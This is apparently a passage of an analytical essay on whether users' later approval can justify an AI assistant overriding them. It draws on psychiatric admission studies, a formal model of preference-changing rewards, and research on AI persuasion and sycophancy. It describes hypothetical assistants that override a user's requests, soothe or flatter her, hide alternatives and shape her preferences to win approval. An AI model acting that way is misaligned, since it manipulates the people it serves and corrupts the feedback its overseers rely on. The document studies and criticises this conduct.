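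The study lost patients at two stages, and the earlier losses are more worrying. Of the 778 people interviewed in the first week, 382 were not interviewed again a year later. Those who remained had been about as satisfied with their treatment in the first week as the whole group, and early satisfaction predicted later approval well, so these losses may not have changed the result much. But another 792 patients never gave a first interview. Of these, 244 refused, and ward staff kept researchers away from 117 others, usually because staff considered the patients too ill or dangerous. Nobody recorded how satisfied these people were. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues suggest that the approval rate might have been lower still if everyone had answered.

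The eating-disorder study has a clearer bias. Patients who completed both questionnaires stayed on the inpatient ward for 22 days on average, while those who completed only one stayed for 12 or 13. People who leave a programme early are presumably less likely to think they needed it, and a second questionnaire after two weeks will miss many of them.

Selecting patients by their first answer can also exaggerate how many change their minds. Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Kane and colleagues re-interviewed 35 patients chosen because they strongly objected to some part of their commitment. People in an extreme mood one day tend to be in a more ordinary one later, so some of the 35 would probably have softened even if the hospital had done nothing for them. The same effect could account for part of the change in any study that follows only the people who first said no.

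### Who asks, and when

A patient who wants to go home has a good reason to tell the staff that she now sees why she had to come. Edelsohn and Hiday criticize earlier studies for questioning people who were still in hospital and perhaps not free to say what they thought. Guarda's results have this problem too, because the patients were still in treatment when they answered the second time. In the ten-country study, 11 per cent of those interviewed after three months were still in hospital.

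Gardner's team reduced the pressure by waiting until patients were at home, introducing the interviewers as researchers and promising confidentiality. About half of the initial objectors still said they had needed to be in hospital, so fear of the staff can't be the whole explanation. None of these studies randomly varied who asked the question, so we don't know how much the interviewer affects the answers.

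Approval rates also vary with when people are asked. Across the eleven European countries, approval rose from 55 per cent after one month to 63 per cent after three. In related interviews at 20 English hospitals, it rose from 45 to 50 per cent over the same period but was only 40 per cent after a year. Different people dropped out at each stage, so this may not be a real decline. Still, a hospital that wanted to report a higher figure could ask at three months and not follow up later.

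### Treatment that changes the judge

Psychiatric treatment is supposed to change how patients think. If a woman believes that her neighbours are poisoning her and medication ends the belief, her new opinion of the hospital results partly from the treatment she is judging. Her opinion still has value, because she may now understand her situation better.

The best support for trusting later endorsement comes from *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009), a study of patients at a London hospital who lacked the mental capacity to make treatment decisions when they were admitted. Most of those who regained capacity approved of the decisions doctors had made for them, even where the doctors had overridden their wishes. Patients who didn't regain capacity were less likely to approve. This is roughly what Stone would expect, since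 the theory depends on the patient recovering her rationality.

Capacity is a better standard than "insight", the psychiatric term for awareness of being ill and needing treatment. In KwaZulu-Natal, patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased about their admission. But the insight scale partly measures whether patients recognize that they need treatment, so we would expect those who score well on it to think better of being in hospital. If doctors also treat continued objection as a sign of poor insight, no patient can show that they were wrong to admit her. A capacity test measures whether she can understand and weigh information, so she can, at least in principle, pass it and still condemn the treatment.

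Gardner and colleagues checked whether patients' other opinions about the admission had also become more favourable, and found that patients reported as much coercion and as little fairness as before. A general improvement in mood therefore doesn't explain the results, because it would probably have improved those opinions too. But patients might have learned to describe their past in their doctors' terms, which stable ratings of coercion don't rule out.

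Katsakou and Priebe report that patients who improved more tended to judge their admission more favourably, which fits the reading of later endorsement as evidence. But some people would have recovered without compulsion, and their recovery might still have raised their approval. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) reports that the English patients made only limited health and social gains on average over the year.

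### Predicting one person's answer

Someone deciding whether to override a refusal needs to know how often people who refuse later approve. Gardner and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the committed patients who had denied needing to be in hospital still denied it after discharge.

Knowing more about the patient does little to help predict later approval. In the English study, neither diagnosis nor severity of symptoms predicted approval after a year. Satisfaction with treatment in the first week did, and each extra point on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of approval by 1.27. If a patient of average satisfaction has a 40 per cent chance of approving, one who is three points more satisfied has a chance of about 58 per cent (0.4/0.6 × 1.27³ gives odds of about 1.37 to 1), and one who is three points less satisfied has a chance of about 25 per cent. Neither prediction is very secure,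 and the doctor can't make either before the admission, because the patient hasn't yet been treated.

Other predictors don't carry over well from one setting to another. People who lived alone were more likely to approve in the English study but less likely across the eleven European countries. Forced medication lowered the approval rate in the ten-country study, but only from 65 to 58 per cent, so knowing whether someone was forcibly medicated does little to predict whether they will approve.

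The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, quoted by Gardner and colleagues, argues that if a reasonable number of patients later approve of their treatment, doctors may have been right not to give the patients' refusals too much weight. The approval doesn't cancel those refusals. This is an argument for a policy, and what counts as a reasonable number depends on what is at stake. Approval from only 40 per cent of patients might be enough to justify a policy that saves lives, but it would be a poor defence of overriding minor choices, such as what people order for dinner.

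Justifying even a policy requires the comparison Howard asks for, but none of these studies followed similar people whose refusals doctors had respected. The studies therefore can't show how many of those people come to regret staying at home.

Alice's assistant can't use the hospital figures to predict whether she will later approve of being overridden. The strongest of them come from people who lost the capacity to decide and then regained it. Alice is hungry on Monday evening, but she can still decide what to eat, so she has no lost capacity to regain that would make her likely to approve.

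## How an AI can produce the endorsement by which it is judged

The doctors in those studies had few ways to influence what a patient would say a year later, but Alice's assistant has more. Between Monday's refusal and Friday's verdict, it may talk to her dozens of times, choose which recipes and articles she sees, and decide whether to ask her opinion at all. Her approval may then depend more on what the assistant did during the week than on whether the refusal was good for her.

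### Five routes to approval

The assistant can change what Alice believes or values, hide alternatives from her, choose when and how to ask her, or pick overrides that people tend to grow attached to.

The assistant could also change her beliefs without a lie like the food poisoning story, by sending her three accurate articles about heart disease and none about how little harm one burger does. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a hypothetical cooking AI that learns what to make from a person's feedback. If the AI can easily convince him to order toast, it will never have to bake a cake again, and a few remarks about how healthy or popular a dish is might be enough. The post also describes a harmless case, in which someone doubts an exotic recipe but then loves the dish.

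A change in values is harder to check. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences that change because people learn something from genuine value change, which leaves people neither better informed nor more rational. If the assistant gets Alice to care more about discipline and less about pleasure, nobody can point to a fact she has wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting shifts after short conversations, so this can happen quickly.

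The assistant can also win approval without changing Alice's mind. In the cooking example, a person who strongly prefers pizza to lasagne may become content with lasagne if the AI never shows him pizza or always fails to bake one, though he would still take the pizza if he could have it. Similarly, Alice may approve of Monday's salad because the assistant never mentioned a grilled chicken burger that would have fitted her diet. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a slower version, in which an AI acts on a person's stated objective while reducing her ability to revise it. The paper adds that a platform may make leaving psychologically difficult. If the assistant has planned all of Alice's meals for a year, she may approve of it because she can't imagine managing without it.

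An assistant can raise its approval rate by choosing the best moment to ask each user. It can ask Alice after a good night's sleep and avoid asking when she is hungry. It can also choose the wording of the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Alice might say yes to "Are you glad you kept to your plan?" and no to "Should I have refused your order?" If the assistant asks only the users who sound cheerful, its approval rate will rise without anyone changing their mind.

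In the last route, the override itself produces the approval, without any separate act of manipulation. Mary's insurer, for example, could make her prefer either health plan just by starting her on it. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak.

Carroll and colleagues give an example based on the cooking game Overcooked. A human player can carry onions to the pots or fetch plates and deliver the finished soups. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much the player prefers onions to plates. Each onion delivered moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate halves it. The player starts at 0, enjoying only the plates, but a robot partner blocks the way to them. Since the player also wants a high score, they carry onions instead, and θ rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Every soup needs three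 onions and only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximizes the player's enjoyment will therefore block the plates. It can do this without persuading the player of anything or hiding what it is doing.

A rule against lying, flattering and hiding things wouldn't stop the robot, or stop an assistant from choosing between overrides by how people feel about them later. Suppose refusing Alice burgers for a year and limiting her to one a week would improve her health equally. After a year of refusals she would have lost her taste for burgers and be grateful, but with one a week she would still like them and resent the limit. An assistant that goes by later endorsement would choose the year of refusals, even though the weekly limit interferes with her less and changes her preferences less.

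### A model in which preferences change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI acts step by step and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, in which the person whose preferences supply the scores can change along the way. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

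- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as what Alice has in her kitchen. A single state is written s.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states (beliefs, moods and values) the person could be in, and θ is one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI, such as refusing an order or placing it. A single action is written a.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
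- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action a in state s and the world moves to state s′. There is one such function for every θ.

The model represents influence through T, because the AI's action can affect which θ comes next. Carroll and colleagues count the AI as influencing Alice if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing.

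The AI follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, over a number of steps H, called the horizon. The step number t runs from 0 to H − 1, and s_t, a_t and θ_t are the state of the world, the action and the person's cognitive state at step t. Different cognitive states may score the same step differently, so the designer has to decide whose scores to use. The final-reward objective uses those of θ_H, the cognitive state in which the person ends up, for every step:

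maximize over π: E_π [ Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Σ adds up the scores of all the steps, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen if the AI follows π, weighted by probability. An AI with this objective tries to bring about the course of events that the person will rate most highly when she looks back from the end. This turns the test of later approval into a target, although the target depends on how much she approves and not only on whether she does.

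An alternative is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step, replacing θ_H with θ_t. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. An appendix to the paper gives the scores, using a mathematically identical story about a personal trainer:

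| What the AI does | Score by Bob's original preferences | Score by his changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose there is only one step. If the AI does nothing, Bob keeps his original outlook and scores the step at +10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the step at +100. The final-reward objective therefore favours showing them, even though Bob would have scored this at −100 beforehand.

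Bob's initial score of −100 doesn't enter the calculation, because the objective counts only the preferences he has at the end, and by then he no longer objects. The AI would still go ahead if he had scored the idea at minus one million. Under this objective, a person can't protect himself by objecting more strongly in advance.

Scoring each step by Bob's current preferences gives his objection some weight. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, because the original Bob is scoring it, and each later one earns 100 from the changed Bob. Here are the totals:

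| Steps | AI does nothing (either objective) | AI always shows conspiracies, scored by current preferences | AI always shows conspiracies, scored by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

With real-time reward, changing Bob increases the total reward only if there are at least three steps. A stronger objection would only delay this. If he scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, it would take thirteen steps for the change to increase the total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases where the AI can change a person once and can't change them back. If the changed person would go on giving higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, changing them yields more real-time reward over any long enough horizon.

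The outcome in this example depends on the scores assigned to Bob. The final-reward objective compares the changed Bob's +100 for the conspiracy theories with the original Bob's +10 for being left alone, although the two scores come from different outlooks. If the original Bob had valued being left alone at +150, the AI would have left him alone in the one-step case. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute whether such scores are comparable. A system that learns from ratings compares them anyway, and it can raise its score by changing people so that they give high ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same problem in recommender systems, which gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

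This can lead an AI to do something that a person opposes both before and after the change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The influence makes them more generous in their ratings, so they then rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They would rather be left alone in either state. Carroll and colleagues use the example to criticize real-time reward, but final reward has the same fault even over one step, since influencing the person earns 20 and leaving them alone earns 5.

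If the AI afterwards asks this person to rate what it did, they will give it a 20, which looks like approval, even though they would say, if asked, that they would rather it had left them alone. A high rating is therefore weaker evidence for an override than what Howard's test requires, a favourable comparison with the alternative.

*Reward function learning* describes a robot that can influence whether its task is cooking or washing. Its best plan is to do some work and then take further steps whose only benefit is to make its task match the work it has already done. By the standard of either task, this plan is worse than cooking and then stopping. An assistant that overrides Alice and then secures her endorsement is doing something similar, and it could have used the effort of securing her endorsement to help her instead.

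In the personal trainer story, which has the same structure as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once she is energized. Many people will side with the original Bob but with the energized Diana. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the scores and how they change can support both judgments. Any reason to trust Diana's later approval more than Bob's has to come from outside the model.

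### How Alice ends up content

In Carroll and colleagues' second story about Alice, she asks her assistant to help her become healthier. Its training rewarded it for maximizing her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it disregards her request, calms her down and supports her unhealthy eating routine. In the end she is truly satisfied and endorses what it did, but the Alice who made the request would have been horrified and called it manipulation.

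In this version, the assistant acts against her request to be healthy, whereas on Monday it acted against her order for a burger. It could have changed her preferences without lying, by reminding her of relatives who ate badly and lived to ninety, praising her for being relaxed about food, and no longer mentioning her blood results. If someone asks her on the final day whether the assistant did right by her, she will sincerely say yes.

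The assistant could probably have produced a different Alice who thanked it just as sincerely for a year of refusals. Like the people in Paul and Sunstein's life-changing cases, she might be happy either way, and the assistant decides which of the two Alices will judge it. Its objective doesn't favour the healthier one. Improving her diet takes months of planning and argument, while soothing her takes a few kind messages, so the assistant is likely to produce the Alice who is content to eat badly.

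### How shaping weakens the evidence

On the evidential reading, Alice's endorsement matters because people endorse good overrides more often than bad ones. A model with invented numbers illustrates how this evidence changes when the assistant shapes people's preferences.

Suppose an assistant overrides one request from each of 100 users. Half of the overrides are good for the user and half are bad, by some standard that doesn't depend on what the user says. If the assistant does nothing to change users' views, 80 per cent of those with a good override later endorse it, and so do 20 per cent of those with a bad one. That makes 40 endorsements of good overrides and 10 of bad ones, so someone who knows only that a user endorsed an override can be 80 per cent confident that it was good.

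Now suppose the assistant tries to persuade everyone who would otherwise object, and succeeds with 90 per cent of them. Among users for whom the override was good, 20 per cent would have objected, so the endorsement rate rises from 80 to 98 per cent. Among users for whom it was bad, 80 per cent would have objected, so the rate rises from 20 to 92 per cent.

| | Endorsements of 50 good overrides | Endorsements of 50 bad overrides | Chance that an endorsed override was good |
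|---|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | 40 | 10 | 40/50 = 80% |
| With shaping | 49 | 46 | 49/95 ≈ 52% |

Before anyone asked the users, the chance that a given override was good was 50 per cent. Learning that the user endorsed it now raises that chance by less than two percentage points. Someone who didn't know about the shaping would conclude that the assistant had become much better at its job, because the overall approval rate has risen from 50 to 95 per cent.

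More generally, if the assistant converts a fraction *c* of the people who would have objected, the chance that an endorsed override was good is (0.8 + 0.2*c*) / (1 + *c*). Converting a quarter of the objectors lowers this chance from 80 to 68 per cent, and converting half lowers it to 60 per cent. Endorsement therefore loses much of its value as evidence well before the assistant can persuade nearly everyone.

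Shaping weakens objections as evidence less than it weakens endorsements. Without shaping, 10 users object to good overrides and 40 to bad ones, so 20 per cent of the overrides that draw objections were good. With shaping, 1 user objects to a good override and 4 to bad ones, so the proportion is the same. If Alice is still angry after a week of soothing messages, her anger is therefore as good a reason as ever to think that the refusal was a mistake. But the number of objections has fallen from 50 to 5, and a company might easily dismiss those 5 as a few difficult customers.

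The calculation assumes that the assistant persuades people equally well whether the override was good or bad. The result is worse if the assistant can tell which overrides were bad and shapes the preferences of only the users affected by them. There are then 40 endorsements of good overrides and 46 of bad ones, so an endorsement lowers the chance that the override was good to about 47 per cent. If the assistant instead merely explains its reasons, and this wins over 90 per cent of objectors to good overrides and no objectors to bad ones, the chance rises to 83 per cent. Persuasion destroys the value of an endorsement as evidence when it also works on users whose override was bad.

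### If endorsement makes the override right

On the constitutive reading, endorsement itself justifies an override, so nothing has gone wrong in the second row of the table. The users' approval justifies 10 of the 50 bad overrides without shaping and 46 with it. The assistant has made 36 more overrides permissible by talking to people afterwards, although those people are no better off by the standard that made the overrides bad.

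An evidential reader who learns that the assistant shaped an endorsement can correct for this by trusting the endorsement less. A strict constitutive reader has no reason to do so, because on that reading the endorsement itself justifies the override and was never evidence of anything else. The strict reading also seems to give the assistant a reason to shape preferences. Suppose the assistant refused Alice's order on Monday, and the refusal is justified only if she endorses it on Friday. If she is still cross on Thursday, the assistant can make its refusal justified by changing her mind before Friday, which an account of justification should not allow.

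Carter's restriction on manufactured consent is the natural reply, and it would probably rule out the soothing messages. But then endorsement no longer justifies anything by itself, because a further standard has to determine which endorsements count. The restriction is also hard to apply when there is no separate manipulation, because a year of refusals can change Alice's tastes without any lies or flattery.

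The evidential reading has a related difficulty, because it needs a standard of good and bad that shaping can't alter. If being satisfied is part of what makes Alice's life go well, then an assistant that soothes her benefits her to some extent. Kanwal and Tran, for example, define the well-being that an AI should promote as including both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. If an override lowers Alice's health by 10 points and the shaping adds 4 points of contentment, the override is still bad for her overall, but it becomes good if the shaping adds 12. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* resists this by denying that satisfying a preference the system has induced is equivalent to flourishing. It associates flourishing with informed commitments that the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. Someone who accepts that view can give Alice's contentment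 little weight, but anyone who thinks that welfare consists entirely in satisfaction, whatever its source, will find it hard to say what the soothing assistant did wrong.

### Approval as a reward and approval as permission

An assistant may be able to shape Alice's preferences without having a motive to do so. A motive here means only that shaping them would raise the score that the system's training maximizes. Whether shaping them would raise that score depends on how the system's design uses her approval.

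*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal test for whether an AI has an "instrumental control incentive" over something, meaning that controlling it is a means to a higher score. The test is to draw a causal diagram and look for a chain that runs from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the AI's score. In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Scoring the system on the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions would break that chain.

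If an assistant is rewarded for Alice's approval, its messages can raise its reward by changing her outlook, which affects how she rates it. The assistant then has an incentive to change her outlook whenever that would raise her rating more than anything else it could do with the same effort. It has this incentive even if it never overrides her, since it could obey every order and still flatter her. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the final-reward objective. A person reads a whole response and then judges it from whatever point of view the response has left them with. Without special precautions, the training may reward a chatbot for winning approval by flattering the person, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

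Approval can also serve only as permission. Suppose an assistant's score depends on Alice's blood results, and a separate rule lets it keep overriding her only while she approves of its past overrides. Her approval is not part of the score, but it may still raise the score indirectly if it preserves the permission, the permission allows more refusals, and the refusals improve her blood results. The assistant has a motive to shape her approval only if all three links hold and she might not approve otherwise. It has no such motive if her verdict comes after its last decision and affects nothing it is scored on, or if it could do as well by persuading her before dinner and never overriding her.

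The two designs also differ in how many objectors the assistant has a motive to convert. In the illustrative model, half of the users endorse their overrides without shaping. Suppose the company lets the assistant continue only if at least 70 per cent do. An assistant that needs approval only as permission to continue can reach that threshold by converting 40 per cent of the objectors, and then has no reason to convert more. An endorsed override would then have a 63 per cent chance of being good. An assistant that gets a reward for every endorsement has a motive to convert all the objectors, which would reduce that chance to 50 per cent.

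The assistant could also reach 70 per cent approval honestly, by choosing its overrides better. If it leaves people's views alone, it needs five in six of its overrides to be good, and an endorsed override then has a 95 per cent chance of being good. The company sees the same approval rate either way, so its rule doesn't favour the honest method. What the assistant does will depend on which method is easier, and learning what is good for each user may be much harder than sending a few reassuring messages.

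An assistant that needs Alice's approval only as permission is more dangerous in one respect than an assistant rewarded for her approval. The rewarded assistant may give up an override that would make her angry, because it can earn as much by pleasing her in some other way. An assistant scored on her blood results has a separate reason to go ahead, so it has a motive to shape her preferences in exactly the cases where she would object.

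Kanwal and Tran propose a condition of this kind, which they call reflective endorsement. An AI's policy is admissible only if the person's dissatisfaction, judged by her final preferences, stays below a set limit. She counts as dissatisfied if she would prefer some "readily available" revision of what happened. If this were the only condition, the AI could meet it by changing her final preferences or by making sure that no better alternative was readily available. They therefore add other limits, including one on how far the AI may shift what she wants.

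An assistant can shape a person's preferences even when it has no motive to. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define incentives for influence to include side effects, which the test in *Agent Incentives* leaves out. Suppose an assistant is scored only on Alice's blood results, and nothing depends on her approval. If it refuses her requests for burgers for a year, she may still lose her taste for them. If she then tells a researcher that she approves of the refusals, the researcher should discount her answer as much as if the assistant had been trying to obtain it.

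A company can also make a system that doesn't plan ahead act as if it did. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that just picks the item with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long a user stays on the site. If the company keeps retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like a system that plans for the long term. In the same way, a company that tests ten versions of Alice's assistant and keeps the one with the highest approval on Friday may be selecting the one that changes her preferences most, even if none of them plans beyond its next message.

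## Evidence that AI systems affect how users judge them

An assistant can manufacture Alice's approval only if talking to it changes what she thinks, the change lasts until someone asks whether she approves, and it makes her think better of the assistant. A company could produce such an assistant by accident if rewarding a system for approval teaches it to influence people. Researchers have tested all of these claims, but mostly one at a time, with different people, topics and AI systems.

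### How often people change their answers anyway

Alice might object on Monday and approve on Friday even if the assistant did nothing in between. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral judgements vary when no AI is trying to influence them. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, based on facts such as how many children each had and how much each drank. Each session included 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

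On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Two answers from the same person will disagree more often than that. For example, if someone departs from her usual answer at random 20 per cent of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The figures cover only the 404 of 1,410 recruits who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and less careful people may vary more. Some of the variation was probably a real change of mind, because statistical models of each person's choices agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

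Any measure of shaping has to subtract this natural change. Suppose 100 users object to a refusal on Monday and 30 of them approve of it on Friday. If 20 of 100 similar users also change from objecting to approving that week without hearing from the assistant, its messages account for only about 10 of the 30. Each experiment needs its own comparison group to estimate the natural change. The kidney study can't be used for this, because judging a stranger's claim to a kidney is very different from judging how an assistant treated you.

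### Whether conversations change people's minds

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push their rating towards the other end of the scale, and four with a chatbot that made neutral conversation.

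When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed in the neutral conversations barely changed. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, so drift could explain the changes. The researchers report further analyses that rule this out, but only 47 people answered the second time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

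Studies of political opinion are much larger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Champion debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did only as well as debaters they had coached. Its advantage seems to come largely from supplying more information faster. Alice's assistant would not have these restrictions, and it would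 know her far better than the AI in these experiments knew the participants.

People don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites one experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, and another in which they seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Such resistance protects Alice somewhat against poor arguments, but less against three accurate articles about heart disease, which offer good but incomplete reasons.

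### How long the change lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o about politics remained a month later. The conversations averaged nine minutes, so even a short chat can have some influence weeks later.

Other changes have lasted better, at least over shorter periods. The shifts in moral ratings had not faded after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found the same for an increase in intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Many people would welcome that change, so a lasting change isn't necessarily manipulative. We also can't tell whether changes in moral views and humility last longer than changes in political opinions or whether the researchers simply asked sooner.

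Any of these effects would last long enough to influence Alice's answer on Friday. Her assistant can also talk to her again on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so its influence doesn't depend on a single conversation. Fading would matter more if a researcher asked her a year after she stopped using the assistant.

### Flattery and approval

An AI can change people's minds without making them think better of it. In the Hong Kong experiment, participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. The main evidence that influence and approval can increase together comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users or flatter them excessively.

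Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is in AI models. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

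They then ran two experiments on how sycophancy affects people, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third. In two of the three, participants imagined they were the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

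Participants then rated themselves and the AI, mostly from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated difference that flattery made, in points, compared with criticism:

| | Imagined dispute, varied style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
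| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people could compare what the AI told them with their own memories. Flattering replies still made people about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and people rated those replies 9 per cent higher. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Alice's assistant may therefore influence her even if she thinks of it as mere software.

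People in the experiments gave all their ratings after the conversation, so they may have liked the AI because it agreed with them, not because it had changed their minds. The experiments also had no neutral AI, so some of the difference could come from the critical AI, which may have made people doubt themselves and dislike it as a result.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The flattering group felt better understood than the other two AI groups, found the conversations more helpful and said they were more likely to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over that time, although the AI kept no memory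 of earlier conversations.

But the flattering group was not significantly more certain of its views than the neutral group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI were no more inclined to blame the other person than those who used a neutral one. Flattery clearly earns an AI more approval than neutrality does, but its effect on how people judge a dispute is much less certain. Neither result directly contradicts Cheng and colleagues, who asked people how right they themselves had been. Flattery did lower people's satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, which the flattering group rated at 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group at 5.70.

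Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI and choose one to continue with, and 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say its advice was the most useful.

If Alice says on Friday that she is happy with her assistant, that may only be because the assistant has been kind to her all week. She could feel this way without having changed her mind about burgers, or even about the refusal. It would help to ask her specifically whether the assistant was right to refuse her order, though her liking for it could still affect her answer.

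### What users approve of in real conversations

Users of a real assistant choose what to talk about, and many arrive already wanting a particular answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and classify them for what the researchers call disempowerment potential, which means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, or that the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

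Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness. The classifiers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

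Sharma and colleagues also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words in a way that didn't reflect their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and some said afterwards that they should have trusted their own intuition.

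The researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same person over time, so the data don't show that people approve at first and change their minds once they have acted. The classifiers also counted expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so the low ratings for those conversations partly follow from the definition. Many users with false beliefs were looking for confirmation, so Claude may have strengthened beliefs they already held.

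Still, the high ratings for conversations in which users adopted false beliefs are a serious problem for anyone who relies on approval. A person who sends a bad message may discover the mistake within the hour, but a person who adopts a false belief can go on believing it for years. Alice on Friday is closer to the person with the false belief. If the assistant's refusals or soothing messages were bad for her, she is unlikely to find out within four days.

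### Whether systems learn to influence people from approval

The studies of flattery and persuasion mostly used AI systems that researchers had instructed to behave in a certain way, so they don't show that a system would learn to influence people because approval was rewarded. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

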